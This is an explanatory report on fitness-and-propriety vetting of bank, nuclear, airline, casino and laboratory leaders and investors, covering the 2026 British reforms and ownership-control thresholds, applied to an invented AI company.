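# Fitness-and-propriety assessment of executives and investors in high-risk technology firms

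## What a fitness-and-propriety assessment is

A fitness-and-propriety assessment examines the people who run or own a firm in an industry where a firm's failure can harm many others. A regulator, or the firm itself under the regulator's rules, checks whether a proposed chief executive knows the business, behaved honestly in earlier jobs and has time for this one. Investors face similar questions about their record and their money. Banks are the best-known case, but airlines, casinos, nuclear plants, defence contractors and laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens also have some version of it.

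Fitness means having the competence, experience and time that a role requires. Propriety means honesty, integrity and financial soundness. Vetting means the whole assessment, whoever carries it out. Financial supervisors made much the same distinction between fitness and propriety in the Joint Forum on Financial Conglomerates' *Supervision of Financial Conglomerates* (1999), a set of papers that the international bodies for banking, securities and insurance supervision released together. One of those papers, the Bank for International Settlements' *Fit and Proper Principles*, lists the usual evidence. Supervisors assess fitness from qualifications, experience and track record, and propriety from criminal records, lawsuits over personal debts, expulsion from professional bodies, sanctions by other regulators and questionable business practices.

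Some of the things supervisors check don't fit neatly under either fitness or propriety. The European Central Bank supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and its *What is fit and proper supervision?* (2016) sets out five criteria: knowledge and experience, reputation, conflicts of interest, time, and the collective suitability of the board. An honest and able director may still have a conflict of interest, for example by owing money to the bank's biggest borrower. Collective suitability concerns the board as a whole, since eight excellent lawyers might each pass alone and still make a board on which nobody understands interest-rate risk.

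A pass applies only to the role assessed. An ECB decision, for example, covers one bank and one position at one moment, so a director who moves to another bank goes through the process again. How much the standards themselves depend on the role is debatable. *Fit and Proper Requirements in the EU Banking Sector. A Step Further* (Arrigoni and Rivolti, 2022) reports the European position that the experience required grows with the complexity of the bank, while reputation is simply good or bad. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is less absolute about reputation. Under its *Assessing fitness and propriety*, an assessor weighing an old breach of the rules considers how senior the person was and how much the breach matters for the new role. The British approach is easier to apply in practice, because most blemishes on a career are neither trivial nor clearly disqualifying.

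Fitness-and-propriety assessments cover senior managers and major investors. Senior managers are people in leadership roles named in the rules, such as chief executive or head of risk. Major investors are those whose stake or influence meets a threshold, which differs between industries. Behind an investor there may be a beneficial owner, the person who ultimately benefits from the stake or controls it, regardless of any companies in between. The BIS principles also cover managers of an unregulated parent company if they steer the regulated firm, but note that this might mislead outsiders into thinking the parent is supervised too.

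### How vetting differs from other kinds of control

Licensing a product means judging the product itself. When an aviation authority certifies a type of aircraft, its engineers study the wings, engines and software, and the certificate holds whichever airline buys the plane. It does not cover whether the airline can afford maintenance or whether its chief executive punishes mechanics who ground an aircraft.

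The FCA has both conduct rules and fitness-and-propriety assessments, and explains the difference in guidance it last updated on 1 September 2026. The conduct rules cover only behaviour connected with the firm's activities, whereas an assessment can also cover private life. Dishonesty outside work is always relevant to an assessment, and violence and sexual misconduct are relevant if they point to a material risk of the same behaviour towards customers or colleagues. However, firms generally need not monitor their employees' private lives, and lawful opinions on social media do not count against anyone merely because colleagues find them upsetting. A breach of the conduct rules does not automatically make a person unfit. The assessor considers how serious and how recent it was, whether the person knew it was a breach, whether it formed part of a pattern, and what the person has done about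 it since.

Lawsuits and prosecutions come after the harm. According to Arrigoni and Rivolti, banking policy traditionally favoured such after-the-fact measures because they leave firms the most freedom. But these measures cannot fully stop one bank's failure from spreading to others, and they are expensive to carry out.

Vetting starts earlier, though how much earlier depends on the rule. Under pre-approval, nobody may take up a role or a stake until the regulator has agreed. Under notification, the firm does the vetting and tells the regulator whom it has appointed. Some European countries combine elements of both. A bank director starts work, the bank reports the appointment within two weeks, and the supervisor then makes its own assessment. *EBA and ESMA consultation on revised joint Guidelines on the suitability assessment*, by the lawyers Huertas, Wilkowski and Baumann, points out that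 a supervisor who assesses people after they are appointed has to remove an unsuitable person from the post instead of keeping them out of it.

Under either system, vetting continues after the appointment. In its July notice *Fit and proper* (2026), the ECB reminds banks that they must immediately report any new fact that could materially change the assessment of a director or other key person.

### What vetting is for

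The most obvious purpose is to keep unsuitable people out. Suppose a bank proposes a finance chief who was convicted of accounting fraud four years ago. Under pre-approval, the supervisor can refuse the appointment before that person takes charge of the accounts. The ECB calls itself the "gatekeeper" of bank boards in this sense.

Refusals are probably uncommon. The ECB does not publish its decisions, but it expects to reject few candidates because banks know the criteria. When it has doubts, it shares them, and the bank or the candidate may then reconsider the application. It can also attach requirements to an approval, such as training or giving up an outside post. Investors may similarly be subject to a mitigation agreement, which sets binding limits on their influence so that the investment can go ahead. A low number of refusals is therefore hard to interpret by itself, since banks may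 never put forward unsuitable candidates, or nearly everyone may pass.

Vetting can also deter misconduct by people already in the industry, if they think they might be caught, because it gives them more to lose. In most trades, the worst likely outcome for a manager who pads an expense claim by a few hundred pounds is dismissal. In British finance, the FCA treats even small-scale fraud as likely to make a person unfit, and a firm must tell the regulator if it sees grounds for withdrawing someone's approval. The regulator may go further and issue a prohibition order, which bars the person from certain roles or from the whole industry.

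An assessment also helps establish who is responsible for what, because nobody can judge whether a person suits a role without knowing what the role is. The FCA wants firms to give the assessor an up-to-date job description when they reassess someone. The *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards to specify the minimum content* (2026) from the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that drafts banking rules, similarly require a large bank to weigh a candidate's education and experience against the duties of the post. Suppose a bank loses heavily on property loans that nobody was watching. If its head of risk was vetted for a job that included watching those loans, the supervisor knows whom to question, and the head of risk can hardly say the task belonged to someone else. Britain's senior managers regime builds on this idea.

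### Why some industries have it and most do not

This kind of vetting tends to appear where customers can't judge a product before buying it, where the firm couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, or both. Nobody vets the owner of a furniture shop in this way, because customers can look at the chairs and the shop can pay for the injury if one collapses.

One failure is that outsiders cannot see the risk. A depositor cannot inspect a bank's loans, a passenger cannot read the maintenance log, and the neighbours of a laboratory do not know what is in its freezers. Depositors and passengers therefore cannot switch to another firm in time, and the neighbours cannot switch at all because they are not customers.

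The other is that the harm is too large for the firm to make good. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1% risk each year of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the owners' expected loss is only $10 million, because they can lose no more than the company is worth. A precaution that costs $50 million a year and removes the risk would prevent far more harm than it costs, but the owners would lose money by paying for it. The threat of a lawsuit does not change this, because the company could not pay the damages.

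Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, uses the same two conditions, hidden information and catastrophic risk, to argue for acting before harm occurs in another industry. (FINRA is the industry-run body that regulates American stockbrokers.) These conditions support acting early but don't show that regulators should examine people in particular, since regulators can also inspect premises or require banks to hold capital against losses. The case for examining people as well is that an inspector sees a firm largely through what its managers choose to show, so a dishonest manager weakens all the other controls.

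Casinos only partly fit the pattern. A crooked casino can hide criminal owners and launder their money, both of which outsiders have great trouble seeing, but it will not cause a catastrophe.

Arrigoni and Rivolti identify several drawbacks of vetting. Broad standards such as "sufficient" experience give the supervisor a lot of discretion, which leaves room for error and arbitrary decisions, and they restrict the freedom to conduct a business protected by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Demanding criteria shrink the pool of candidates, most of all for complex banks and in small countries. Headhunters who know how to find candidates that will pass may gain influence over appointments, though nobody elected them. Arrigoni and Rivolti would keep the system but fit the requirements more closely to each post, especially the chairs of a board's specialist committees. That addresses their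 objection to disproportionate burdens better than their objection to discretion, because someone still has to decide what each post needs.

### From licensing statutes to bank boards

The idea is older than modern bank supervision. The American aviation statute of 1938 required an airline to be "fit, willing, and able" before it could carry the public. Britain's Banking Act 1987 made it a condition of authorisation that every director, controller and manager be a fit and proper person for the position. When Parliament was replacing the country's financial laws at the end of the 1990s, *Fitness and propriety in financial services in the 21st century* (2000) called the condition "probably uncontroversial" if stated blandly. It said the harder questions were how a person should demonstrate fitness and how the regulator should verify it, and it looked for answers in the practice of the courts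 and other regulators.

International standards spread the test. In 1997 the Basel Committee, a group of national bank supervisors, published 25 core principles. Under the third, licensing authorities should examine the competence and integrity of a bank's proposed directors and senior managers. Modest criteria followed in 1999: relevant skills, no criminal or regulatory record that made a person unfit, and at least one director with sound knowledge of the bank's intended business.

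Australia initially rated its own bank supervision highly but later adopted a formal test. The Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Background to the fit and proper test* (2002) recounts that the Reserve Bank of Australia judged the country compliant with almost all the principles of bank supervision in 1997. Four years later the banking supervisor, APRA, found it materially non-compliant with two, including the one on vetting managers. Banks told APRA about new directors in advance, but APRA had no formal test to apply to them. The government considered making APRA approve every appointment but rejected this as too expensive. It preferred to let banks run their own checks under APRA's standards and to give APRA the power to remove people who failed them.

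The 2008 financial crisis led to a much stricter approach in Europe. It exposed weak boards, poor risk management and little effective oversight of executives, according to the ECB's *Fit and proper for better governance*. The ECB took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in November 2014 and within a few years had decided more than 6,000 fit-and-proper cases under the differing laws of 19 countries. The standard for experience also rose. Arrigoni and Rivolti note that the ECB presumes a chief executive has enough experience after ten recent years in banking or finance, a good part of them in senior management.

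The rules are still getting stricter. In February 2026 the EBA (2026) opened a consultation on guidelines for new EU rules that also require supervisors to assess the finance chiefs and heads of control functions of large banks. Huertas and colleagues add that in countries that assess directors after appointment, large banks must now apply at least 30 working days before a top executive or the board's chair takes up the post. The basic criteria have changed far less than the procedure. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, put honesty, competence and financial soundness first in its 2013 guidance, *The Fit and Proper test for Approved Persons*, and the FCA still does.

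### Six industries compared

The details depend on the country as well as the industry. The table takes one well-developed system for each.

| Industry | Who | For what | By whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks (EU) | Directors, key control and finance heads, major investors | Competence, repute, independence, time | The bank first, then the supervisor | Before or soon after appointment; before a large purchase of shares |
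| Nuclear power (US) | Licence applicant, its owners, staff with plant access | Technical ability, funding, foreign control, trustworthiness | Nuclear Regulatory Commission; the operator for staff | Before a licence, transfer or access |
| Airlines (US) | Owners and key managers | Competence, finances, compliance record, citizenship | Department of Transportation | Before service starts; after major changes |
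| Defence contractors (US) | Key managers and foreign owners | Reliability with secrets, foreign influence | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Before classified work, then continuously |
| Casinos (Nevada) | Owners, directors, key employees | Character, criminal ties, source of money | Gaming Control Board and Gaming Commission | Before a licence or a controlling stake |
| Pathogen laboratories (US) | Owners, responsible official, staff with access | Criminal record, terrorist links, other legal bars | FBI checks; health or agriculture officials decide | Before access, then every three years |

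The assessments used in banking and aviation come closest to examining both fitness and propriety in full. The FBI checks laboratory staff almost entirely for propriety, comparing each person against a list of legal bars without assessing whether they would manage a laboratory well. In nuclear power, the regulator directs most of its questions at the company rather than its chief executive. Foreign control matters a great deal for reactors, airlines and defence work, but strictly speaking it is neither a fitness nor a propriety issue, since a competent, honest foreign owner may still answer to another government.

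Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face no general fitness-and-propriety test. The American state laws written for them, surveyed in the AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

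## Choosing who approves a leader before appointment

Industries that vet their leaders differ over who makes the final decision before someone starts work. Pre-approval rules give that decision to the regulator, while notification rules let the firm decide and inform the regulator. Some rules let a firm appoint anyone who is not on a list of disqualified persons. Others only require the firm to publish its leaders' backgrounds, so that investors and customers can judge them.

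Suppose a company wants to hire a finance chief who misled the auditors in an earlier job, was allowed to resign quietly, and was never prosecuted. Under pre-approval, the regulator may have a file on the episode and can refuse the appointment. Under notification, the outcome depends on whether the new employer finds out and objects. A list of disqualified persons would not help, because no court or regulator put this candidate on one. With disclosure, the public would learn where the candidate had worked but probably not why the job ended.

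Pre-approval by a regulator makes most sense where a bad appointment mainly hurts outsiders. The regulator is under no pressure to fill the vacancy, and it may hold confidential information from every firm where the candidate has worked. But people blame a regulator for approving a bad candidate and rarely for rejecting a good one, so it has reason to be slow and cautious. Approval also blurs responsibility, since a board that chose a bad chief executive can say that the regulator agreed.

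Notification is quicker and leaves the responsibility with the firm, which knows the job and has interviewed the candidate. Its weakness is that a board that has spent six months recruiting a new chief executive will be reluctant to look for problems that would force it to restart the search.

A list of disqualified persons is inexpensive to administer and predictable. British courts can ban the director of a failed company from running any company for two to 15 years. American law keeps people convicted of crimes of dishonesty out of insured banks unless the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation consents. Officials have little room for favouritism when the test is whether a conviction exists. However, such a list stops only people who have already been caught, and it does nothing about incompetence.

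Disclosure rules interfere least with a firm's choice of leaders. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must describe their directors' and executives' recent careers and certain legal troubles from the past ten years. Shareholders who dislike what they read can sell their shares, but people who live near a nuclear plant can't protect themselves that way.

### How the British regime works

Britain combines several of these arrangements in its Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The regime began with banks in 2016 and covered most regulated financial firms by 2021, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). It was a response to the financial crisis, after which a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers could avoid blame because so many decisions were collective.

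The regime designates certain roles as senior management functions, including the chief executive, the head of risk and the chair of the board's audit committee. Before filling one of these roles, a firm assesses its candidate's fitness and propriety, then applies to the regulator for approval. Banks and large insurers deal with both the PRA and the FCA, so the industry calls them "dual-regulated".

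The application comes with a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what the candidate will answer for. The regulators also list duties that a firm must assign to a senior manager, such as preventing criminals from using the firm to launder money. Larger firms must draw up a map of how the statements fit together, so that unassigned duties are easy to spot.

The Certification Regime covers staff below the senior managers who could seriously harm the firm or its customers, such as traders and mortgage advisers. Their employer, rather than the regulator, must assess each of them every year and certify that they are fit and proper.

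The last element is the duty of responsibility. If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can take action against a senior manager, but it must show that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where the breach happened and did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament had originally planned to make senior managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before the regime started.

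Conduct rules for senior managers also require them to take reasonable steps. In 2023 the PRA fined the former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, £81,620 under one of these rules over a 2018 computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts.

### The changes of April 2026

The government and the regulators want to halve the regime's burden on firms. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation 2025* (2025) singled out yearly recertification as a cost with limited benefits. Respondents mostly agreed, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). Firms with many certified staff reported carrying out thousands of assessments a year, and several respondents called the certificate a formality that added little to what they already had on file.

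Parliament had written the yearly assessment into statute, so the regulators could not abolish it themselves. On 22 April 2026 they announced the changes they could make without a new law, the most significant of which concerns unexpected vacancies. A firm that suddenly lost a senior manager used to have 12 weeks to find a replacement and get them approved. According to the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), the firm now has 12 weeks to submit an application, and the regulators then have up to three months to decide. An unapproved stand-in could therefore hold the post for almost six months.

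Several firms wanted 24 to 26 weeks just to apply. The PRA refused, because it expects firms to plan for the departure of their leaders and thought a longer period would become normal. It also made the stand-ins subject to the conduct rules for senior managers. Two of the eight respondents who commented opposed this, but it seems reasonable when someone can run part of a bank before any regulator has approved them.

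The other changes are smaller. The FCA (2026) expects the number of certification roles to fall by about 15%, because firms no longer have to certify the same person for overlapping roles. It also raised many of the size thresholds for its strictest requirements by 30% to reflect inflation since 2019. Firms may now submit updated statements of responsibilities within a six-month window instead of after every change. A senior manager who moves to another company in the same group no longer needs a new criminal record check if the gap between the two jobs is no more than a month.

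At the same time, the government announced that it would change the law. Under its bill, some senior roles would still need pre-approval, while the regulators could move others to notification. The law firm Simmons & Simmons calls this a dual-track system in its *SMCR+ View* (2026). People appointed through notification would still be senior managers, with the same duties and exposure to enforcement.

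### The proposals of October 2026

On 22 October 2026 the FCA and the PRA published proposals for using these new powers. The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) presents them as support for economic growth. The regulators would keep pre-approval for core executives and switch to notification for senior non-executive roles, reports Norman (2026), in *Braddick sets out banking watchdog vision with £2bn overhaul*. (Non-executives sit on the board and oversee the managers without running the business themselves.)

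The Certification Regime would end. According to EconoTimes, about 139,000 people now hold some 261,000 certified functions. Their employers would still have to make sure they were competent and suitable, but would no longer have to certify them each year. For most staff below senior manager, firms would no longer report a disciplinary case to the regulator unless it ended in dismissal or a final written warning, and they would have up to 14 months to report those that did.

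The FCA estimates that all this would save firms £229.9 million a year, or about 53% of what the regime costs them. That implies the regime currently costs firms roughly £430 million a year. The FCA puts the net benefit over ten years at £1.91 billion, after one-off transition costs of £61.7 million.

This ten-year figure appears to leave out the cost of any extra misconduct. At a discount rate of 3.5%, ten years of savings at £229.9 million a year are worth about £1.98 billion today. Subtracting the transition costs leaves about £1.92 billion, very close to the FCA's total. So the estimate mostly measures what firms would save. Whether the public would also gain depends on how much harm the present checks prevent.

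EconoTimes reports that the FCA concedes less oversight could leave the regulators with less information and fewer tools for preventing harm. The FCA relies on firms' remaining duties and senior managers' accountability as safeguards, but these depend partly on information. When the FCA judges a person's propriety, it asks whether a breach was part of a pattern, and firms would stop reporting the minor breaches that could show one.

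The consultation closes on 22 January 2027. The FCA hopes to publish final rules in the first half of that year and apply them in the second half, if Parliament passes the bill in time. The LMA, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, has called for faster implementation (Recamara, 2026, *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul*).

Ireland's central bank also plans to cut by 60% the number of financial roles that need pre-approval (The Irish Times, *Central Bank plans 60% cut in finance roles requiring pre-vetting*, 2026). An external review had found that Ireland's list of these roles was significantly longer than those of other countries.

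### Is notification good enough for senior roles?

HM Treasury's main argument for notification is that it would make hiring faster and cheaper. Firms could promote people internally without waiting for a regulator, and regulators could spend their time on the most important roles. Firms also told the Treasury that long approval times make it harder to recruit from abroad. They cited other obstacles too, such as British rules that delay bonuses and the prospect of personal liability, which deters Americans in particular.

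Slow approvals now look like a weaker reason for reform than they would have been in 2024. The PRA cut the median time for deciding on a senior manager from 62 days in the winter of 2024–25 to 28 days a year later. In the latest quarterly figures the FCA cites, it decided 94.7% of applications within two months, and the PRA decided 98%. The government still wants to make two months the legal limit.

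However, the official figures may make the regulators look faster than they are. The clock starts only once an application is "complete", and Salem and Borley (2026) argue in *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA* that the regulators use this to give themselves more time. Their examples are firms seeking a licence or buying another firm, so it is unclear how often the same thing happens with senior managers. If it happens often, the obvious remedy would be to measure the delay from the day the application arrives, which would not require giving up pre-approval.

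Lawyers have warned that notification could let in "bad apples", according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. A minority of those who replied to HM Treasury expected standards under notification to vary between firms, and feared that supervisors would lose track of turnover among senior staff. They also thought a firm might appoint someone unsuitable under pressure from its group headquarters.

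The worry about headquarters is probably the hardest to answer. Suppose a foreign bank sends one of its favourites to a senior post at its London subsidiary. The London board is supposed to assess this person, but the parent company owns the subsidiary and can replace the board. A regulator can reject the appointment much more easily than the board can.

It is not surprising that the critics were a minority. The consultation drew only 58 responses, and almost all the organisations named as respondents are financial firms or bodies that represent the industry and its professions. The FCA's consumer panel is one of the few exceptions. The consultation is good evidence of what the regime costs firms, but it offers little evidence of how the people the regime protects would view the change.

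In one important concession, the government would let regulators require pre-approval at a particular firm, even for a role that other firms could fill by notification. Regulators would also keep the power to act against a senior manager after the appointment. The first power is more useful against bad appointments, but regulators have to know which firms to use it on.

### American banks: approval mainly for the troubled and the new

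American bank regulators have worked roughly this way for decades. A healthy bank can usually appoint a new chief executive without seeking regulators' approval, as long as the person has no disqualifying conviction. Examiners grade its management later, during regular inspections.

The rules change when a bank gets into trouble. Under a law Congress passed in 1989, during the savings and loan crisis, a bank that is short of capital or otherwise in "troubled condition" must give its regulator at least 30 days' notice before it adds a director or senior executive. The regulator can block the appointment because of the candidate's competence, experience, character or integrity. This is much closer to pre-approval than to notification in the British sense, even though the law calls it "notice". The law also covered young banks and banks with new owners until Congress removed them in 1996, but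 regulators still commonly impose a similar condition when they approve a new bank.

This approach saves a lot of work, since most banks are neither new nor in trouble, and it focuses effort where a bad appointment would do most damage. The drawback is that supervisors have to notice the trouble first, and by then the managers who caused it have been in charge for years. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, went without a chief risk officer for most of 2022 and collapsed in March 2023. Yet according to the Federal Reserve's own review, supervisors still rated it 3 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5, and a rating alone puts a bank in troubled condition only at 4 or 5.

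### Vetting by employers in the English health service

The English health service is an example of a system in which employers do nearly all the vetting. In 2013 a public inquiry reported on appalling care at Stafford Hospital and called for a fit-and-proper test for the directors of hospital trusts, the public bodies that run English hospitals. The government introduced one in November 2014. Directors must be of good character, have the necessary competence and experience, and have had no part in serious misconduct or mismanagement at a care provider.

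Each trust applies the test to its own directors, and nobody outside the trust decides whether a director is fit. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, checks only whether the trust has followed a proper process.

In 2018 the government asked Tom Kark, a barrister, to review the test, after an inquiry into a failing Liverpool trust whose former executives had moved to other posts in the health service. The Kark review, which he wrote with Jane Russell and published in 2019, found that the test neither ensured that directors were fit for their posts nor stopped unfit ones from moving between trusts. Employers often treated it as a form to fill in. Bland references and confidential settlements meant that a new employer might never learn why someone had left.

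The review explains how unfit directors could be appointed. A trust that wanted to get rid of a bad director had little reason to warn the next trust, and no public body could bar the director from the sector. The review relied largely on interviews and written evidence, so it does not show how many unfit directors were appointed.

Kark recommended common standards of competence, a central database of directors and compulsory references. He also proposed a new body with the power to disbar directors for serious misconduct. The health service was slow to act on much of this, and did not introduce a national framework until September 2023. Under that framework, a trust must write a standard reference whenever a board member leaves, even if no new employer has asked for one.

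British finance already has remedies for both of these problems. Firms must obtain references covering the past six years before they appoint a senior manager, and the FCA and the PRA can issue prohibition orders. The failure in hospitals therefore does not predict what notification would do in banks, but it suggests that vetting by employers needs honest references and an outside body that can remove people, and that regulators should be careful about weakening either.

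In July 2025, the government announced plans for a law that would let the Health and Care Professions Council, which already regulates paramedics and physiotherapists, bar senior health managers who had committed serious misconduct. This would add a list of disqualified people to the checks employers already make. A manager who had silenced whistleblowers at one hospital would find it much harder to start again at another, but employers would still judge whether a director is competent.

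## Deciding which leaders and investors to assess

Vetting rules have to define whom they cover, whether a regulator or an employer does the vetting. For leaders, the rules can list job titles or cover anyone who shapes the firm's decisions in practice. For investors, they can set a percentage of the shares or votes, or cover anyone with actual influence over the firm. Most systems combine formal criteria with a test of actual influence, because each is easy to evade on its own.

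### Leaders without a title

If the rules list the job titles that require assessment, a firm knows in advance which appointments need vetting, and nobody has to argue about who really runs it. But a list can miss the person in control. Suppose the founder of an AI company would fail the assessment because of an old fraud conviction. The founder resigns as chief executive, takes no other post, and chooses as successor a loyal deputy who phones every evening for instructions. The regulator vets the deputy, who is honest and competent, but not the founder, who still makes the decisions.

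An outside consultant with no board seat or shares can have the same kind of power if the board adopts nearly everything they recommend. British company law treats people as "shadow directors" if the board usually acts on their instructions, but it exempts professional advice. A consultant could easily fit their recommendations into that exemption.

Some rules cover people who do a leader's job as well as those who hold the title. The fit-and-proper test for English hospitals applies to directors and to anyone who does a director's job under another name. The American rule for troubled banks covers anyone who does the work of a chief executive or finance chief, whatever their title. It also lets the regulator add other people with significant influence over major policy decisions, even if the bank does not employ them.

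The Federal Reserve uses a similar definition to determine whether an investor has placed its own people in a bank's management. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021) defines a senior management official as anyone who takes part, or has the authority to take part, in major policymaking other than as a director. That would cover the founder in the example if the regulator knew about the phone calls.

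Influence is hard to prove, however. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Prudential assessment of acquisitions and increases in control* (2024) lists signs that a shareholder has significant influence, such as minutes showing that the board almost always follows the person's recommendations. Someone who wants to avoid vetting can make recommendations by phone. A test of influence therefore works better for removing a hidden leader after evidence turns up than for pre-approval, which depends on somebody reporting that leader at the start.

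### An invented company and its owners

Bank law has detailed rules for deciding which investors to assess. These rules do not apply to AI developers, although New York has an ownership-disclosure rule for them. An invented AI company can still illustrate how the bank rules work.

The company has 100 million shares. Its two founders own 5 million each, and each of their shares carries ten votes. The other 90 million are ordinary shares with one vote each. The founders therefore hold 100 million of the 190 million votes.

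| Holder | Shares | Share of capital | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two founders together | 10 million | 10% | 52.6% |
| Investment fund | 9 million | 9% | 4.7% |
| Investment vehicle | 20 million | 20% | 10.5% |
| Staff and small investors | 61 million | 61% | 32.1% |

The vehicle is a company that exists only to hold this stake for its investors. Nobody listed in the last row owns more than 2 million shares.

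### The European and British thresholds

In EU banking law, an investor needs the supervisor's approval before acquiring a "qualifying holding". The *Final Report on Joint Guidelines on the Prudential Assessment of Acquisitions*, by the European Supervisory Authorities (the three EU agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets), defines this as a holding that amounts to at least 10% of the capital or voting rights, or that makes it possible to exercise significant influence over the firm's management. The investor has to apply again before reaching 20%, 30% or 50%, since an investor who is suitable to own 10% of a bank might not be suitable to own half of it.

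British law has the same thresholds. Under section 181 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, a person counts as acquiring control of a financial firm with 10% of its shares, 10% of its votes, or a smaller holding that gives significant influence. The Gambling Commission's *Change of corporate control* applies the same three tests to casinos and betting firms.

The founders need to be assessed despite their small economic stake, because a large enough share of either capital or votes is sufficient. Each has only 5% of the capital but 26.3% of the votes, which is above the 20% threshold. If they act together, they are above the 50% threshold. The vehicle has only 10.5% of the votes, but its capital share is exactly 20%, which meets the 20% threshold. The fund is below 10% on both measures.

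The fund still needs approval if it could exercise significant influence, even if it never does. The European Supervisory Authorities tell supervisors to consider whether an investor can appoint a director, has extra rights under a contract, or does regular and substantial business with the firm. Supervisors also look at who owns the other shares. A 9% holder may dominate a company whose other shares belong to thousands of people, but here the founders can outvote everyone else. To have significant influence, the fund would probably need something more, such as a veto over changes to the business plan, which the PRA counts as a sign of influence.

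An investor can also cross a threshold without buying anything. If the company bought back and cancelled 10 million ordinary shares from its staff and small investors, the fund's 9 million would become 10% of the remaining 90 million. Under both the EU and the British guidance, the fund would have to notify the supervisor as soon as it found out, even if it intended to sell enough shares to go back below 10%.

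### American presumptions of control

US banking law has two overlapping sets of rules for investors, one of which covers individuals as well as companies. *Change in Bank Control* (2023), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires anyone who wants 25% or more of any class of a bank's voting shares to give the Federal Reserve 60 days' notice, and the Federal Reserve can block the purchase. The Federal Reserve also presumes that an investor who would hold at least 10% of a class would gain control if the bank has shares registered under federal securities law, as listed companies do, or if nobody else would own more of that class. The investor can try to rebut this presumption.

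The result can depend on what counts as a class. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2021), shares belong to the same class if they vote together on everything except matters that affect only one type of share. The investor's percentage is then its share of the votes or of the number of shares, whichever is greater. If all the shares in the invented company vote together, the fund has 9%, although it casts only 4.7% of the votes. If the ordinary shares vote separately on, say, the election of some directors, they form their own class of 90 million, and the fund has exactly 10%. In a listed company, whether the fund had to give notice would depend on whether the charter provided for that separate vote.

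The founders have to give notice either way, since each has 26.3% of a single class or half of a separate one. The vehicle has 20% of a single class or 22.2% of the ordinary shares, so the Federal Reserve would presume control if the company were listed. If the company were unlisted, the presumption would apply only if the ordinary shares formed their own class, because the vehicle would then be the largest holder in it.

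The other set of rules covers companies that control banks. These companies must be supervised by the Federal Reserve themselves. A company has control if it holds 25% of any class of voting shares or can choose most of the board. Below 25%, the Federal Reserve considers a company's votes together with its other ties to the bank. The table lists the main ones. An investor at a higher level is also subject to the tests for the levels below.

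| Voting shares | Ties that create a presumption of control |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | A quarter of the board; the chief executive; two senior managers; business worth 10% of the firm's revenue or expenses; a contractual right that restricts major decisions |
| 10% or more | More than a quarter of a board committee with binding powers; business worth 5%, or on terms that differ from the market's |
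| 15% or more | The chair of the board; one senior manager; business worth 2% |

Suppose the AI company spends $10 billion a year and has less than that in revenue. An investor with 5% of the voting shares could sell it just under $1 billion worth of services a year without creating a presumption of control. The vehicle, with 20%, would reach the limit at $200 million. Fixed limits are easier to apply than a general test of significant influence, because an investor can work out its position before signing anything, but they also let investors arrange their affairs to stay just below a limit.

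In the US, an investor with less than 5% of the votes can hold a non-voting stake of up to 33% without being presumed to have control, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Federal Reserve's Final Rule on Control*. The Federal Reserve presumes control when an investor has a third of the total equity, whatever its votes. In the EU, an investor with no votes would need approval long before its share of the capital reached 30%. The EU rule seems more suitable for a company that constantly needs new money, because its managers will listen to someone who has supplied 30% of its capital and might supply more.

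### Investors who act together

An investor who wanted 12% of a bank without an assessment could ask a friend to buy half. EU, British and American rules therefore add up the holdings of people who act in concert. EU supervisors look for shareholder agreements, family ties, money from the same source and a consistent pattern of voting together. When it consulted on its guide for investors, the ECB (2023) confirmed that an agreement to act in concert can be implicit.

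Two shareholders' holdings can be added together even if one of them only agrees not to vote. In one of the PRA's examples, a shareholder with 2% of the votes agrees not to use them, which helps another shareholder with 9%. The PRA treats each as having 11%. In the invented company, if an employee with 2 million shares agreed always to vote with the fund, each would be treated as holding 11% of the capital and would need approval. However, someone who consistently follows a stated policy of never voting, as part of an investment programme, has not made an agreement with anyone.

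If supervisors applied the concept of acting in concert too broadly, shareholders would be afraid to talk to each other. Under the EU guidelines, shareholders can discuss what to raise with the board, call a special meeting or agree to vote the same way on executive pay without being treated as acting in concert for that reason alone. Agreements about who sits on the board get more scrutiny, and the supervisor considers how many directors are involved and whether the balance of power would shift. The PRA is more relaxed and would not normally treat shareholders as acting in concert just for agreeing to appoint or remove one particular director, though it might if they worked together to take control of the board.

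Unless the investors show otherwise, American regulators presume that close relatives, including parents-in-law, are acting together. They presume the same of companies under common control and of parties to any agreement, even an unwritten one, about buying or voting the shares.

In the Federal Reserve's rules for companies that control banks, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Control over securities* generally treats a company with at least 5% of a class of shares as also controlling any shares that its directors, senior managers and their immediate families own. If the boss of the investment fund personally owned 1.5 million shares in the AI company, the fund's counted stake would rise from 9% to 10.5%.

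### Owners behind owners

Assessors also need to look at who owns the vehicle. Suppose a foreign government's investment fund owns 60% of the vehicle and controls it. The EU guidelines treat a controlling owner as having the vehicle's whole stake, so the fund has 20% of the AI company. The fund decides how the vehicle votes all 20 million shares, so multiplying 60% by 20% to get 12% would understate its power.

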